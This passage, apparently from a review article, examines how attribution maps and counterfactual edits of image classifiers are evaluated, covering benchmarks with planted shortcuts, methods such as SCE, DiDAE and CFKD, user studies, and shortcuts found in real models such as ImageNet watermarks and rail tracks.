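The choice of layers matters more than the penalty itself. On the photographs that Elliott and colleagues used for tuning, the localisation error ranged from 0.425 to 0.574 depending on which layers they penalised, and was highest when they penalised only the last one. They tuned on the first 1,000 photographs and tested on the first 2,000, so the final figures probably overstate the method's accuracy slightly.

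The last two rows of the table are more worrying, because neither map uses the classifier. A map made by subtracting a blurred copy from a photograph shows only where the sharp detail is, yet it scored better on both deletion and insertion than a map of the classifier's gradient (0.19 and 0.51). Pointing at the centre of every photograph hit the object 69.6% of the time. A map can evidently score well just by reflecting how people take photographs.

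In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) deliberately built useless maps. One had the value 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels, yet it did about as well as real attribution maps on Average Drop, a common score that measures how much the label's probability falls when the photograph is multiplied by the map. A map of all ones gets a perfect score because it leaves the photograph unchanged. Multiplying by 0.5 only darkens the photograph, and the classifier presumably still recognised what was in it.

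Elliott and colleagues checked that their maps depend on the classifier by replacing its trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer and working backwards. The highlighted area spread from the object to other objects and textured regions, and then mostly disappeared. Any explanation of a classifier should pass this test, but one that passes can still highlight the wrong features.

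### Why the object's location is an imperfect answer

In some of the photographs that Elliott and colleagues list as failures, the map highlights the legs of a person behind a lawnmower, children near a tricycle, or people in front of a mountain. These count as errors because the highlighted pixels aren't part of the labelled object. But photographs of lawnmowers often include someone pushing one, so a classifier could well have learned to use the legs, and the map would then be correct to highlight them. The spoon that Fong and Vedaldi found to matter for "chocolate sauce" would also have counted as an error.

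Asking people to judge the maps has the same weakness. Domeniconi and colleagues give the example of a set of X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A classifier trained on them would learn to look for the cross, and people would reject a map that correctly highlighted it.

They therefore made images in which the background gives no clue to the label. Each shows one of six geometric shapes, such as a filled circle or an empty triangle, at a random size, position and colour on a crowded page from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six shapes appear on the same backgrounds, and the test images use new backgrounds. The networks labelled about 99% of the test images correctly, so they must have used the shapes, and a map that highlights the background is wrong.

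Even here, the outline of the shape is only approximately the right answer. A network might need only the corners to tell a square from a circle, but a map showing only the corners would score lower for omitting the rest of the outline.

Domeniconi and colleagues used these images to test the scores as well as the maps. Average Drop agreed least with the true quality of a map. Scores based on removing pixels did better if they filled the gaps from the surroundings and compared removing the most important pixels first with removing the least important first. The best score on these images was their own, which adds checks on the map's size and consistency. None of the ten attribution methods they compared searches for a minimal perturbation, so the study supports this way of testing but doesn't show how well perturbation maps would do.

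### Planting a shortcut

A stricter test plants a feature that the classifier should *not* use and checks whether the explanation reveals it. Bender and colleagues built such a benchmark in 2025 along with their own search method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE). It has three kinds of images with a shortcut:

- **Squares.** The correct label depends on the brightness of a small square, but the brightness of the background usually agrees with it. The background covers many more pixels and stays in place, so the network learns to use the background.
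- **Tagged faces.** The task is to recognise smiles in CelebA photographs, and a copyright tag in the bottom right corner tends to accompany one of the two labels.
- **Tissue.** All the malignant samples come from one hospital and all the benign ones from another, so a network can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease.

Their central measure is whether a flip carries over to another network. They train a new network to imitate the classifier, from different random starting weights, and count how many of the flips it shares:

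$$\text{carry-over} = \frac{\text{flips that also occur in the imitation}}{\text{all flips}}.$$

Like Crawford and colleagues' comparison between copies of a network, this test looks for quirks of one set of weights. But their copies learned from the data, while the imitation learns from the classifier and should also pick up its shortcuts, which matters for a benchmark of this kind. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) describes a related score for tabular data, which multiplies the probability the classifier gives the target label by the probability a separately trained model gives it. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the score is 0.18. The low score might mean that the edit exploits a quirk, or that it reveals a shortcut only the classifier learned.

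Bender and colleagues also measure whether the edits change the right feature. When the square is bright and the background dark, or the reverse, the network has to follow one of them, so these cases show how often each feature dominates. The dominance score is the share of edits that mainly change the dominant feature, divided by the share of cases in which that feature dominates. If a network followed the background in 90% of such cases and the edits mainly changed the background in 45%, the score would be 50%.

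Two more measures use lists of features, such as the brightness of the square and of the background, instead of pixels. If $\Delta$ lists how much an edit changes each feature, then

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{avg}|\Delta|}{\max|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{diversity} = 1 - \cos(\Delta_1, \Delta_2),$$

where the average leaves out the largest change, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ belong to two edits of the same image. An edit that changes four features by 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 has a sparsity of 0.92. Two edits that change the same features in the same proportions have a diversity of 0.

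### What the planted tag exposed

The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 trained to recognise smiles, with and without the tag. FastDiME is a faster version of DiME. The last column is the flip rate multiplied by the carry-over, which is the share of all tagged faces that had a flip the imitation shared.

| Method | Flip rate, no tag | Carry-over, no tag | Flip rate, tag | Carry-over, tag | Flips that carried over, tag |
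|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 99.0% | 98.0% | 34.0% | 55.9% | 19% |
| DiME | 100.0% | 91.0% | 88.5% | 12.4% | 11% |
| FastDiME | 100.0% | 78.0% | 57.5% | 14.8% | 9% |
| SCE | 81.0% | 92.6% | 94.0% | 100.0% | 94% |

Without the tag, the three older diffusion methods appear to work, and ACE outperforms SCE. With the tag, DiME still flipped 88.5% of the labels, but only 12.4% of those flips carried over. Its flip rate therefore overstates the share of decisions it explained, which is closer to one in ten.

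DiME did badly in a different way on the tissue images. It flipped 93% of the labels and 44.6% of the flips carried over, but its dominance score was 2.1%, so its edits hardly ever concentrated on the feature the classifier mostly followed. SCE flipped only 53%, though all of those flips carried over and its dominance score was 64.8%. SCE was also weaker on tagged faces when the classifier was a vision transformer. It flipped 66.5% of the labels there, and 63.9% of the flips carried over.

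A high carry-over can mislead if the flip rate is very low. ACE had a carry-over of 100% on the squares but flipped only 3.4% of the labels.

### Why smoothing made such a difference

SCE uses a diffusion model to keep the image realistic and applies a mask at every step to keep most of it unchanged. Its two new parts are a lock, which stops a second edit from repeating the first, and smoothing, which deals with irregularities in the classifier's scores.

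Suppose the classifier's margin depends on a single feature $x$, and is

$$f(x) = x + 0.2 \sin(10x).$$

The margin rises with $x$ overall and reaches zero only at $x = 0$, but its slope is $1 + 2\cos(10x)$, which varies between −1 and 3. A search that starts at $x = 1$ and takes small steps downhill gets stuck at $x = 1.05$, where the margin is 0.87. Averaging the margin over nearby inputs, using a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.3, reduces the ripple to about 1% of its original size. The slope is then close to 1 everywhere, and the search goes straight to the boundary.

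Averaging an image classifier in this way would take too long, so Bender and colleagues train a second network to imitate it. They give this network smoother activation functions and train it on altered images, including blends of two images and images with adversarial perturbations. SCE follows the second network's gradient until the original classifier changes its label.

They removed one part of SCE at a time and repeated the test on the squares:

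| Version of SCE | Flip rate | Carry-over | Dominance score | Sparsity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100.0% | 96.1% | 103.9% | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| No diffusion model | 48.5% | 41.4% | 55.1% | 88.8% | 74.8% |
| No smoothing | 2.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 37.0% |
| No masks or L1 penalty | 100.0% | 93.6% | 25.8% | 61.7% | 6.5% |
| No lock | 98.0% | 89.0% | 90.5% | 94.0% | 7.4% |

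Without the diffusion model, fewer than half the flips carried over, which fits the earlier evidence that plain searches tend to exploit quirks. Without smoothing, the search rarely flipped a label, so the other figures in that row come from very few images. This part of the comparison changes one thing at a time on the same classifier, and the effects are large, so it is better evidence than the comparison with other methods. But it covers only the squares, which have four underlying features (the two brightnesses and the square's position).

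### Is the smallest change the wrong goal?

Bender and colleagues object to minimal change as the main goal partly because people may not understand the result. If a person's expression already puts a photograph close to the boundary between "smiling" and "serious", the smallest change that flips the label may be a faint mixture of unrelated pixels. A definite change to the mouth would be easier to understand. They also argue that the nearest flip can result from a local irregularity in the scores, even among realistic images, while a good explanation should show how the scores vary over larger distances. They still want some limit on the change, because an arbitrary image with the other label would differ in irrelevant ways as well as relevant ones. They propose changing only a few meaningful features, by as much as necessary.

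The argument about irregularities is persuasive as a way to explain what the classifier relies on in general, but weaker for a single decision. In the example above, the ripple is as much part of the classifier as the overall slope, and it could determine the label of an input close to the boundary. An applicant refused because of such an irregularity would want to know about it, but a smoothed explanation would leave it out.

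The benchmark also favours SCE somewhat. Bender and colleagues chose the measures, and SCE has a separate mechanism for almost every one of them. Its edits follow the gradient of one imitation of the classifier, and the carry-over test then uses another imitation of the same classifier. Both imitations probably lack many of the same quirks of the original. DiME and ACE follow the classifier itself, so they don't have this advantage. However, SCE counts a flip only if the original classifier's label changes, so the imitation affects which edit the search finds but not whether it counts as a flip.

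Limiting the size of the change evidently helped the search isolate the background. When Bender and colleagues removed the masks and the L1 penalty, which limit the change, the dominance score fell from 103.9% to 25.8% and diversity fell from 95.5% to 6.5%. The experiment therefore supports combining a limit with smoothing and a generator rather than dropping minimality.

In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, some of the same researchers (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) point out that their carry-over measure can't detect a meaningless edit that works on many networks, such as an adversarial pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data. They reran SCE on a classifier that recognises blond hair, and 96.5% of its flips carried over. But in a random sample of the edited faces, they found that SCE had often flipped the label by painting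 masks and textures on the faces. On the tissue images, SCE's carry-over was 78.9%, down from 100% in the 2025 results.

### Recovering a planted water jet

The 2026 paper also gives up on stopping at the boundary. Its method, DiDAE, describes an image by its position in the internal space of a pretrained network such as CLIP. It then moves that position along one direction at a time, where each direction is supposed to stand for one feature, and a diffusion model draws the result. If $P(z)$ is a linear approximation of the classifier's margin at position $z$, with weights $w$, then a step along direction $v_k$ reaches the boundary at a length of

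$$\delta_k^* = -\frac{P(z)}{w \cdot v_k}.$$

DiDAE uses this length only to check whether a flip is likely. The edit itself moves the feature to the most extreme value it takes in a set of real images.

For a test with a known answer, Bender and colleagues trained a classifier on ImageNet photographs of fireboats and lifeboats, keeping only the fireboats with a visible water jet and the lifeboats without one. They then ranked a published set of 6,144 directions by how many labels each could flip, and the water-jet direction came first. The linear approximation predicted 444 flips for it. The real classifier changed its label on 109 of the drawn images, and in 92 of those the edit had measurably changed the water-jet feature in the intended direction.

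For another direction, which an automatic method had named "hertfordshire", the approximation predicted 309 flips, but only 4 passed both checks. Ranking by the approximation alone would have put this direction second. This is a good reason to draw the edited image and run the real classifier on it, whatever method produced the edit.

The test was somewhat easier than a real investigation would be. Bender and colleagues had used the water-jet direction to select the training photographs, and the method later had to find that same direction, so the set was certain to contain a suitable one. A real shortcut may not match any direction in the set.

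They also found that a failed flip doesn't rule out a feature. The hair-colour classifier relied on both hair colour and sex. Changing only one left the other supporting the original label, and whether the label flipped was "close to a coin toss". The rule "a and (b or c)" has the same problem.

### Did the classifier learn what the researchers planted?

Planting a feature in the data doesn't guarantee that the classifier uses it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the correct label from those that influence the model's prediction, and an explanation of the model should show the latter. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that answers derived from synthetic data are trustworthy only if the researchers also build the model by hand. Several networks can fit the same data equally well while relying on different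 features. A handmade model such as the loan classifier avoids this uncertainty, but it is much simpler than the networks people want to explain.

Researchers can at least measure how much a trained network relies on the planted feature by changing only that feature. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) tests a classifier that detects fluid around the lungs, trained on X-rays in which the condition was deliberately linked to the view from which the image was taken. The researchers redraw each X-ray as if from the other view and count how often the diagnosis changes. With the strongest link, the change rate was 0.593, compared with 0.115 for a classifier that had also trained on redrawn images. Measuring accuracy alone can't reveal this reliance on the view if the test images contain the same link. However, to use the method, researchers must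 already suspect a particular feature and have a generator that changes only that feature.

How well a method does may also depend on the kind of shortcut. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a benchmark of clothing items pasted onto CIFAR-10 photographs. The shortcut is either a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. The strength of the link between shortcut and class can be 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95, where 0.1 would be chance. A search with a mask suits the coloured square much better than the colour cast. Bender and colleagues (2026) note that SCE's methods for keeping edits sparse and diverse don't work when features overlap in the image, for example when one covers all of it. The squares and the copyright tag are therefore favourable cases for SCE.

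### Features that help without predicting the label

The right answer is debatable for one kind of feature. Suppose a spot on a photograph has brightness $x_1 = s + d$, where $s$ differs between healthy and diseased tissue and $d$ is the lighting. The background has brightness $x_2 = d$. The background is useless for diagnosis by itself, but subtracting it removes the lighting, so the best classifier uses $x_1 - x_2 = s$. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor.

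The classifier gives the two features weights of 1 and −1. The smallest L2 change that lowers the margin by 2 darkens the spot by 1 and brightens the background by 1, so half of the change falls on a feature that has nothing to do with the disease. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the same result for a more realistic case, in which both features are noisy and the noise is correlated. With a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the weights are in the ratio 1 to −1.01, so the nearest counterfactual changes the suppressor slightly more than the feature that carries the signal. Deletion tests also rate the suppressor as important, because removing it makes the classifier's predictions worse.

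In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) treat importance given to suppressors as a false positive. Their method, PatternLocal, takes a local linear approximation of the model and measures how each feature varies with the approximation's output. In the example, the output is $s$, which is unrelated to the lighting, so the background gets an importance of zero. They tested the method on *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a benchmark of images with small block shapes on a noisy background, and it did better than the other methods they compared. In the versions with smoothed noise, background pixels near a shape can act as suppressors, but the answer key contains only the shape's own pixels, so a map that correctly showed that the classifier uses those background pixels would get a lower score.

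Whether that is fair depends on what someone wants to learn. A doctor who hopes to discover signs of a disease should ignore the background, since brightening it in a photograph doesn't affect the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns that changing a suppressor may change the prediction without affecting the real outcome. But someone checking the classifier would want to know that brighter lighting behind the spot can turn "diseased" into "healthy", and PatternLocal's map would not show this.

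## What people learn from perturbations, and shortcuts found in real models

A method can recover a planted feature and still not help the person who looks at its edits. Ratings of the edited images, such as those Boreiko and colleagues collected, also don't show whether the edits help.

### Can people name the decisive features?

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, asked 240 people which attributes of an image a classifier relied on. They invented two animals, each made of eight blocks, so that nobody would have prior knowledge. The animals differ in one pair of legs, which is shifted inwards in a "Peeky" and outwards in a "Stretchy". When the legs were in between, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour gave the classifier extra information. Rounder blocks were correlated with outward legs only where the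 legs already made the label clear. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the label.

The classifier was an invertible network $\varphi$, which turns an image into a list of features and can turn the features back into an image. Its score is $f(x) = w \cdot \varphi(x) + b$, and the counterfactual is

$$\tilde x = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(x) + \alpha w\big),$$

which changes the score by $\alpha \|w\|^2$. Among the features, this is the shortest L2 route to any chosen score. The classifier draws the edited image itself, so no separate generator can add features of its own.

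One group of participants saw rows of such edits, which covered a range of scores and so went well beyond the minimal change. A second group saw 50 unedited images in five columns, sorted by the classifier's score. A third saw images with highlighted regions for "concepts", which are patterns that an automatic method extracted from the network's internal activity. All participants had an academic degree, watched three short tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests. They then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier and received a £0.40 bonus per correct answer.

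To establish the correct answers, the researchers changed one attribute at a time and measured the effect on the score. The R² column gives the share of the variation in that effect explained by a linear relation with the attribute. The last three columns give the share of participants who answered correctly.

| Attribute | R² | Example images | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 0.93 | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
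| Colour (relevant) | 0.75 | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 0.31 | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 0.01 | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 0.00 | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Sixt and colleagues had predicted that counterfactuals would beat the example images, but the overall difference could easily be chance (p = 0.44). With 62 people in the counterfactual group and 71 in the example group, the study can't rule out a modest benefit. Two annotators had removed 18 of the 80 people who saw counterfactuals, but only 9 of the 80 who saw example images, because their written answers suggested that they had misunderstood the task. These removals may even have favoured counterfactuals. People shown concepts did worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

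The results for single attributes are more informative, although the researchers hadn't planned these comparisons in advance. Counterfactuals helped people see that the legs and the colour mattered, but misled some of them about the background. The edits also changed the background slightly, by 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.66 for the legs. Twenty-one participants noticed this change, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered. They were partly right, since changing only the background flipped 2.6% of predictions, not far below the 3.9% for block shape, but the flips had no consistent direction.

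The edits also gave a poor idea of how much each attribute mattered. They changed block shape almost as much as leg position (0.62 against 0.66), yet changing only the shape moved the score by a median of 0.58, compared with 2.49 for changing only the legs. The edits probably changed both because shape and leg position vary together in the training images. This problem evidently remains even without a separate generator.

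Some participants expected a relevant attribute to hold in every image. They reasoned that colour couldn't matter because both animals came in blue, and most of them failed to identify it as relevant. People who thought in terms of likelihood did better. A short explanation of how classifiers use partial evidence might help as much as a better edit, though nobody tested this in the study.

Simple inspection also works outside the laboratory. Sixt and colleagues point out that Twitter users discovered, by looking at the results, that the site's image-cropping algorithm favoured white people over people of colour. Bender and colleagues (2026) report that, in user studies, attribution maps helped people judge a model's decisions no better than the nearest training examples did. Diffusion models now produce much cleaner edits than the 2022 network, but people may not learn more from them. Bender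 and colleagues list a blinded study with people as future work for their method.

The participants had a list of five attributes to consider, but someone investigating a real model has no such list. An edit may be most useful in that case because it can suggest a feature nobody had thought of.

### A watermark and a green apple

Boreiko and colleagues found a shortcut while making L1.5 edits towards "Granny Smith", ImageNet's label for a green apple. Marks resembling text kept appearing in the edited photographs. In one example, the edit changed their robust ResNet-50's prediction from "bell pepper" with 95% confidence to "Granny Smith" with 94% confidence.

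Almost none of the Granny Smith training photographs contain text of their own, so the researchers suspected watermarks. They checked the 1,300 photographs by hand and found watermarks on 90, 53 of them from the picture agency iStockphoto. Other labels also have watermarked photographs, but apparently none has such a large share from one agency.

They then imitated the iStockphoto watermark and added it to test photographs. The bell pepper was labelled a "Granny Smith" with 65% confidence, although no search had adjusted its pixels. The table shows the watermark's effect across the test set for three classifiers, two of which had no adversarial training. Precision is the share of photographs labelled "Granny Smith" that show one, and recall is the share of real Granny Smiths that get the label.

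| Classifier | Accuracy, all labels | Precision, "Granny Smith" | Recall, "Granny Smith" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5% → 50.4% | 61.1% → 43.8% | 73.3% → 70.0% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.0% → 62.3% | 90.3% → 53.2% | 93.3% → 83.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 86.6% → 84.1% | 90.3% → 68.3% | 93.3% → 93.3% |

This is a good example of using a robust model to find a candidate feature and then testing it on ordinary models. The large drop in precision probably comes from a small number of photographs. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 30 photographs per label, or 30,000 in all. If so, the watermark raised the number of wrong "Granny Smith" labels from 3 to 22 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and from 3 to 13 for EfficientNet-B7. The watermark does influence these models, but only weakly, and it is seldom enough to change a label by itself.

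The watermark also lowers accuracy more generally, because its lines resemble parts of objects such as bows and safety pins. But a general loss of accuracy can't easily explain the extra "Granny Smith" labels. If the ordinary network's new errors had been spread evenly across ImageNet's 1,000 labels, each label would have gained about 4, but "Granny Smith" gained 19. EfficientNet-B7 was also trained on JFT-300M, a much larger private collection of photographs, which Boreiko and his co-authors suggest contains the same watermarks. That may be true, but the model's training on ImageNet would be enough to explain the result.

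The same paper describes two more shortcuts. Editing a photograph of a coral reef towards "tiger shark" produced a shark, but editing it towards "white shark" produced a grid. Many training photographs of white sharks were taken from protective diving cages and show parts of the cage. Since the reef photograph contained no white shark, its attribution map could hardly have revealed this association. Edits towards "tench", a fish that anglers like to hold up to the camera, sometimes added fingers or faces. Researchers already knew about the tench shortcut, so this example shows only that the edits can recover a known one. The evidence for the cage shortcut consists of the edits and the training photographs, and it was not tested in the way the pasted watermark was.

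L2 edits also showed all three shortcuts, but the L1 edits contained too many artefacts to be useful.

### Rail tracks and freight cars

In the Granny Smith case, someone had to notice a pattern in the edits. DiDAE, the October 2026 method that moves an image along one dictionary direction at a time, instead ranks the directions by how often they flip the classifier's label. Bender and colleagues tested it on the planted water jet and also on a classifier in which they had planted nothing. This second classifier distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars in ImageNet photographs, using a single linear layer on top of DINOv3, a large pretrained vision network.

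A penalty in the linear approximation first narrows the 6,144 directions to a few, which are then tested. As with the water jet, a flip counts as verified only if the real classifier changes its label on the drawn image and the intended feature has moved the right way.

Only four directions had verified flips. The first, which an automatic method had named "bin", changes the body of the car, so it reflects what the label means. The second, "tracks", had 40 verified flips, and the third was graffiti, which Neuhaus and colleagues had reported as a shortcut for freight cars in 2023. The edits also corrected the automatic names. The direction named "tracks" represents a view straight down a receding line, often with no car in it, and the classifier labelled such an empty track "freight car". Choosing the direction with the strongest response in these photographs would have given "trains", which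 doesn't explain how the classifier tells the two kinds apart.

However, the 40 flips don't isolate the effect of the rails, because these edits often recompose the whole scene, as Bender and his co-authors acknowledge. Pasting rails into real photographs of passenger cars, as in the earlier copy-and-paste tests, would test that effect more cleanly.

They then retrained the classifier to ignore the tracks. Its average accuracy over the four groups (freight and passenger cars, each with and without tracks) rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, which they describe as removing about a fifth of the remaining error. But before the retraining, the classifier had mislabelled only 1 of 28 freight cars with tracks and 1 of 17 passenger cars with tracks, so the tracks rarely misled it on real photographs. One photograph in the group of 28 changes the average by 0.9 points, which is about the size of the whole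 improvement.

The repair of the fireboat classifier is better evidence. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on photographs without a water jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on photographs with one, as it should if the classifier had depended too much on the jet. For both pairs of labels, the paper's first author decided which directions counted as shortcuts.

Cases like these can prove that a particular shortcut exists, but not what share of a model's shortcuts a method finds, because nobody has the complete list and researchers seldom publish searches that turned up nothing. Boreiko and his co-authors describe three shortcuts among 1,000 labels but don't say how many labels they examined. For freight cars, the shortcuts reported from the 2023 search included graffiti but not tracks, so that search missed one if the tracks are a genuine shortcut. DiDAE may have missed others, since it can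 find only features that have a direction in its dictionary. Researchers can count the misses when they plant the features themselves, but planted features may be easier to find than shortcuts that arise by accident.

### Retraining on counterfactuals that a teacher has judged

The repair method is called counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe it in detail. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.) The method works as follows:

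1. A search edits each training image until the classifier changes its label.
2. A teacher compares the edit with the original and decides whether the true label has changed as well.
3. If it hasn't, the edit joins the training data under the original label. Otherwise, the method discards it.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged data, and the cycle can repeat.

Suppose a classifier calls an unsmiling face "smiling" once the search has darkened the watermark. The teacher sees that the person still isn't smiling, so the classifier gets a new training example of an unsmiling face with a dark watermark, a combination that was rare in its original data. The teacher has to know what a smile is but doesn't need to suspect the watermark. The method works even when the original data contain no such faces.

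Validation accuracy can't show whether the repair worked if the validation images contain the same shortcut. CFKD instead tracks the share of edits for which the teacher agrees that the label has changed. This share rises as the classifier comes to rely on the same features as the teacher.

As a control, the researchers used a teacher that judged at random, and the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. This is a weak control for the effect of extra images, because wrong labels themselves reduce accuracy. The researchers also ran a better control, using images that a diffusion model had varied without targeting the classifier's weaknesses. Adding these images did not change accuracy on three of the five data sets.

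Retraining also provides a test of the edits that doesn't depend on how they look. An edit that exploits a quirk teaches the classifier little, while one that isolates a shortcut helps remove it. With the same procedure but different search methods, average accuracy over the groups changed as follows:

| Data | Before retraining | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
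| Smiles with a tag | 51.4% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Tissue from two hospitals | 55.3% | 55.3% | 48.4% | 50.8% | 78.7% |

ACE did as well as SCE on the tagged faces but did not help on the other two data sets, so a search that finds one kind of shortcut may miss another entirely. By the same test, Bender and colleagues (2026) found that DiDAE's edits removed 35.5% of the group error of a hair-colour classifier, compared with 23.4% for SCE, which often painted masks and textures on the faces. SCE still did better on the squares, with 90.6% compared with 77.0% for DiDAE.

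### A shortcut in microscope images

One of the five data sets comes from toxicology. To test whether a chemical harms the ovaries of rats' female offspring, laboratories count follicles at different stages in microscope images. A primordial follicle has a single flat layer of granulosa cells around the egg cell, and a growing one has at least one more layer. Growing follicles are also usually larger. Of the 1,507 images, 776 show small primordial follicles and 459 show large growing ones, so a rule based only on size would classify 82% of them correctly.

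The researchers noticed this link in a preliminary analysis, before they made any counterfactuals, so the edits confirmed an existing suspicion. In the example they show, the edit for the original classifier changed the follicle's size, while the edit made after CFKD changed the inner granulosa cells.

Accuracy on real images supports this reading. In the 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender report that the uncorrected classifier was right on 84.5% of test images, but on only 48.1% in the worst of the four combinations of stage and size. CFKD raised the lowest group accuracy to 66.7% and the average over the four groups to 83.9%. How much the average improved is less certain, because Delzer and Bender give the average before the repair as 72.5%, while the 2025 paper gives 65.9%. Both report the same final average.

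### CFKD and other repairs

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other ways of repairing a classifier:

- **DFR** retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from each group.
- **Group DRO** gives more weight to the groups on which the classifier does worst.
- **P-ClArC** estimates the direction that represents the shortcut inside the network and removes it.
- **RR-ClArC** estimates the same kind of direction and penalises the network for responding to it.

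All four methods need labels that show which images contain the shortcut. Every data set except the follicles had only 1,000 images for training and validation. In the even versions, the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of images of both classes. In the uneven versions, it agreed in 98% of images of one class, and the other class was split equally. The table gives the average accuracy over the groups when the four methods had the true shortcut labels.

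| Data and shortcut | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background, even | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Squares, background, uneven | 68.1% | 73.9% | 77.1% | 85.2% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Smile, watermark, even | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Smile, watermark, uneven | 59.4% | 58.2% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
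| Blond hair, sex, even | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Blond hair, sex, uneven | 76.2% | 76.9% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
| Tissue, hospital, even | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Tissue, hospital, uneven | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Follicles, size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD ranked first in six of the nine settings and second in two. On the uneven tissue data, it did not improve results, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

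Both authors also worked on the 2025 paper, so this is not an independent replication, and the CFKD scores for the four even data sets and the follicles match that paper's exactly. The teacher was a network trained on balanced data without the shortcut, so CFKD benefited indirectly from images the other methods never had. A human teacher also improved a classifier in the 2025 experiments, though less than such a network did, and only on squares with a weaker shortcut. DFR had to reuse training images the classifier had mostly memorised, instead of the fresh ones its inventors recommend. The rarest groups had only two validation images each, which makes the choice of settings unreliable for every method that depends on those images.

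Bender and colleagues (2026) compared CFKD with deleting the shortcut's direction from a pretrained network's features, using a classifier built on those features. For hair colour, deletion removed 22.6% of the group error and CFKD removed 70.6%. They explain that the network spreads a concept over several redundant directions, so removing only one may fail. This matters for explanation too, because an edit along one direction can reveal that a classifier uses the concept without showing everywhere it does so.

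### Finding the shortcut without being told

In practice, an investigator has no labels for an unknown shortcut. Delzer and Bender therefore also tried to obtain them with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups images with similar attribution maps. If a network classifies some faces by the mouth and others by the watermark, the two sets should form separate clusters, which a person can inspect.

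Only the squares gave consistently accurate labels. In the evenly watermarked set, SpRAy labelled 30 unsmiling faces as having a bold watermark, but only 20% of them had one. The researchers obtained no usable labels for hair colour. They knew which shortcut they were looking for and tried many settings, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have got the same results. The errors also affected the repairs. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC left the follicle classifier at 68.8%, worse than before the repair.

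The study doesn't test whether people would find more shortcuts by looking at counterfactuals, because CFKD's teacher only judges edits and never has to name the feature. Some of SpRAy's apparent failures may also have been discoveries of other shortcuts. On the hair-colour data, it often grouped faces by background colour. On the tissue data, it picked out a few images with a black bar across them, all from the same class. Delzer and Bender had no labels for either feature, so they couldn't measure whether the classifiers relied on them.
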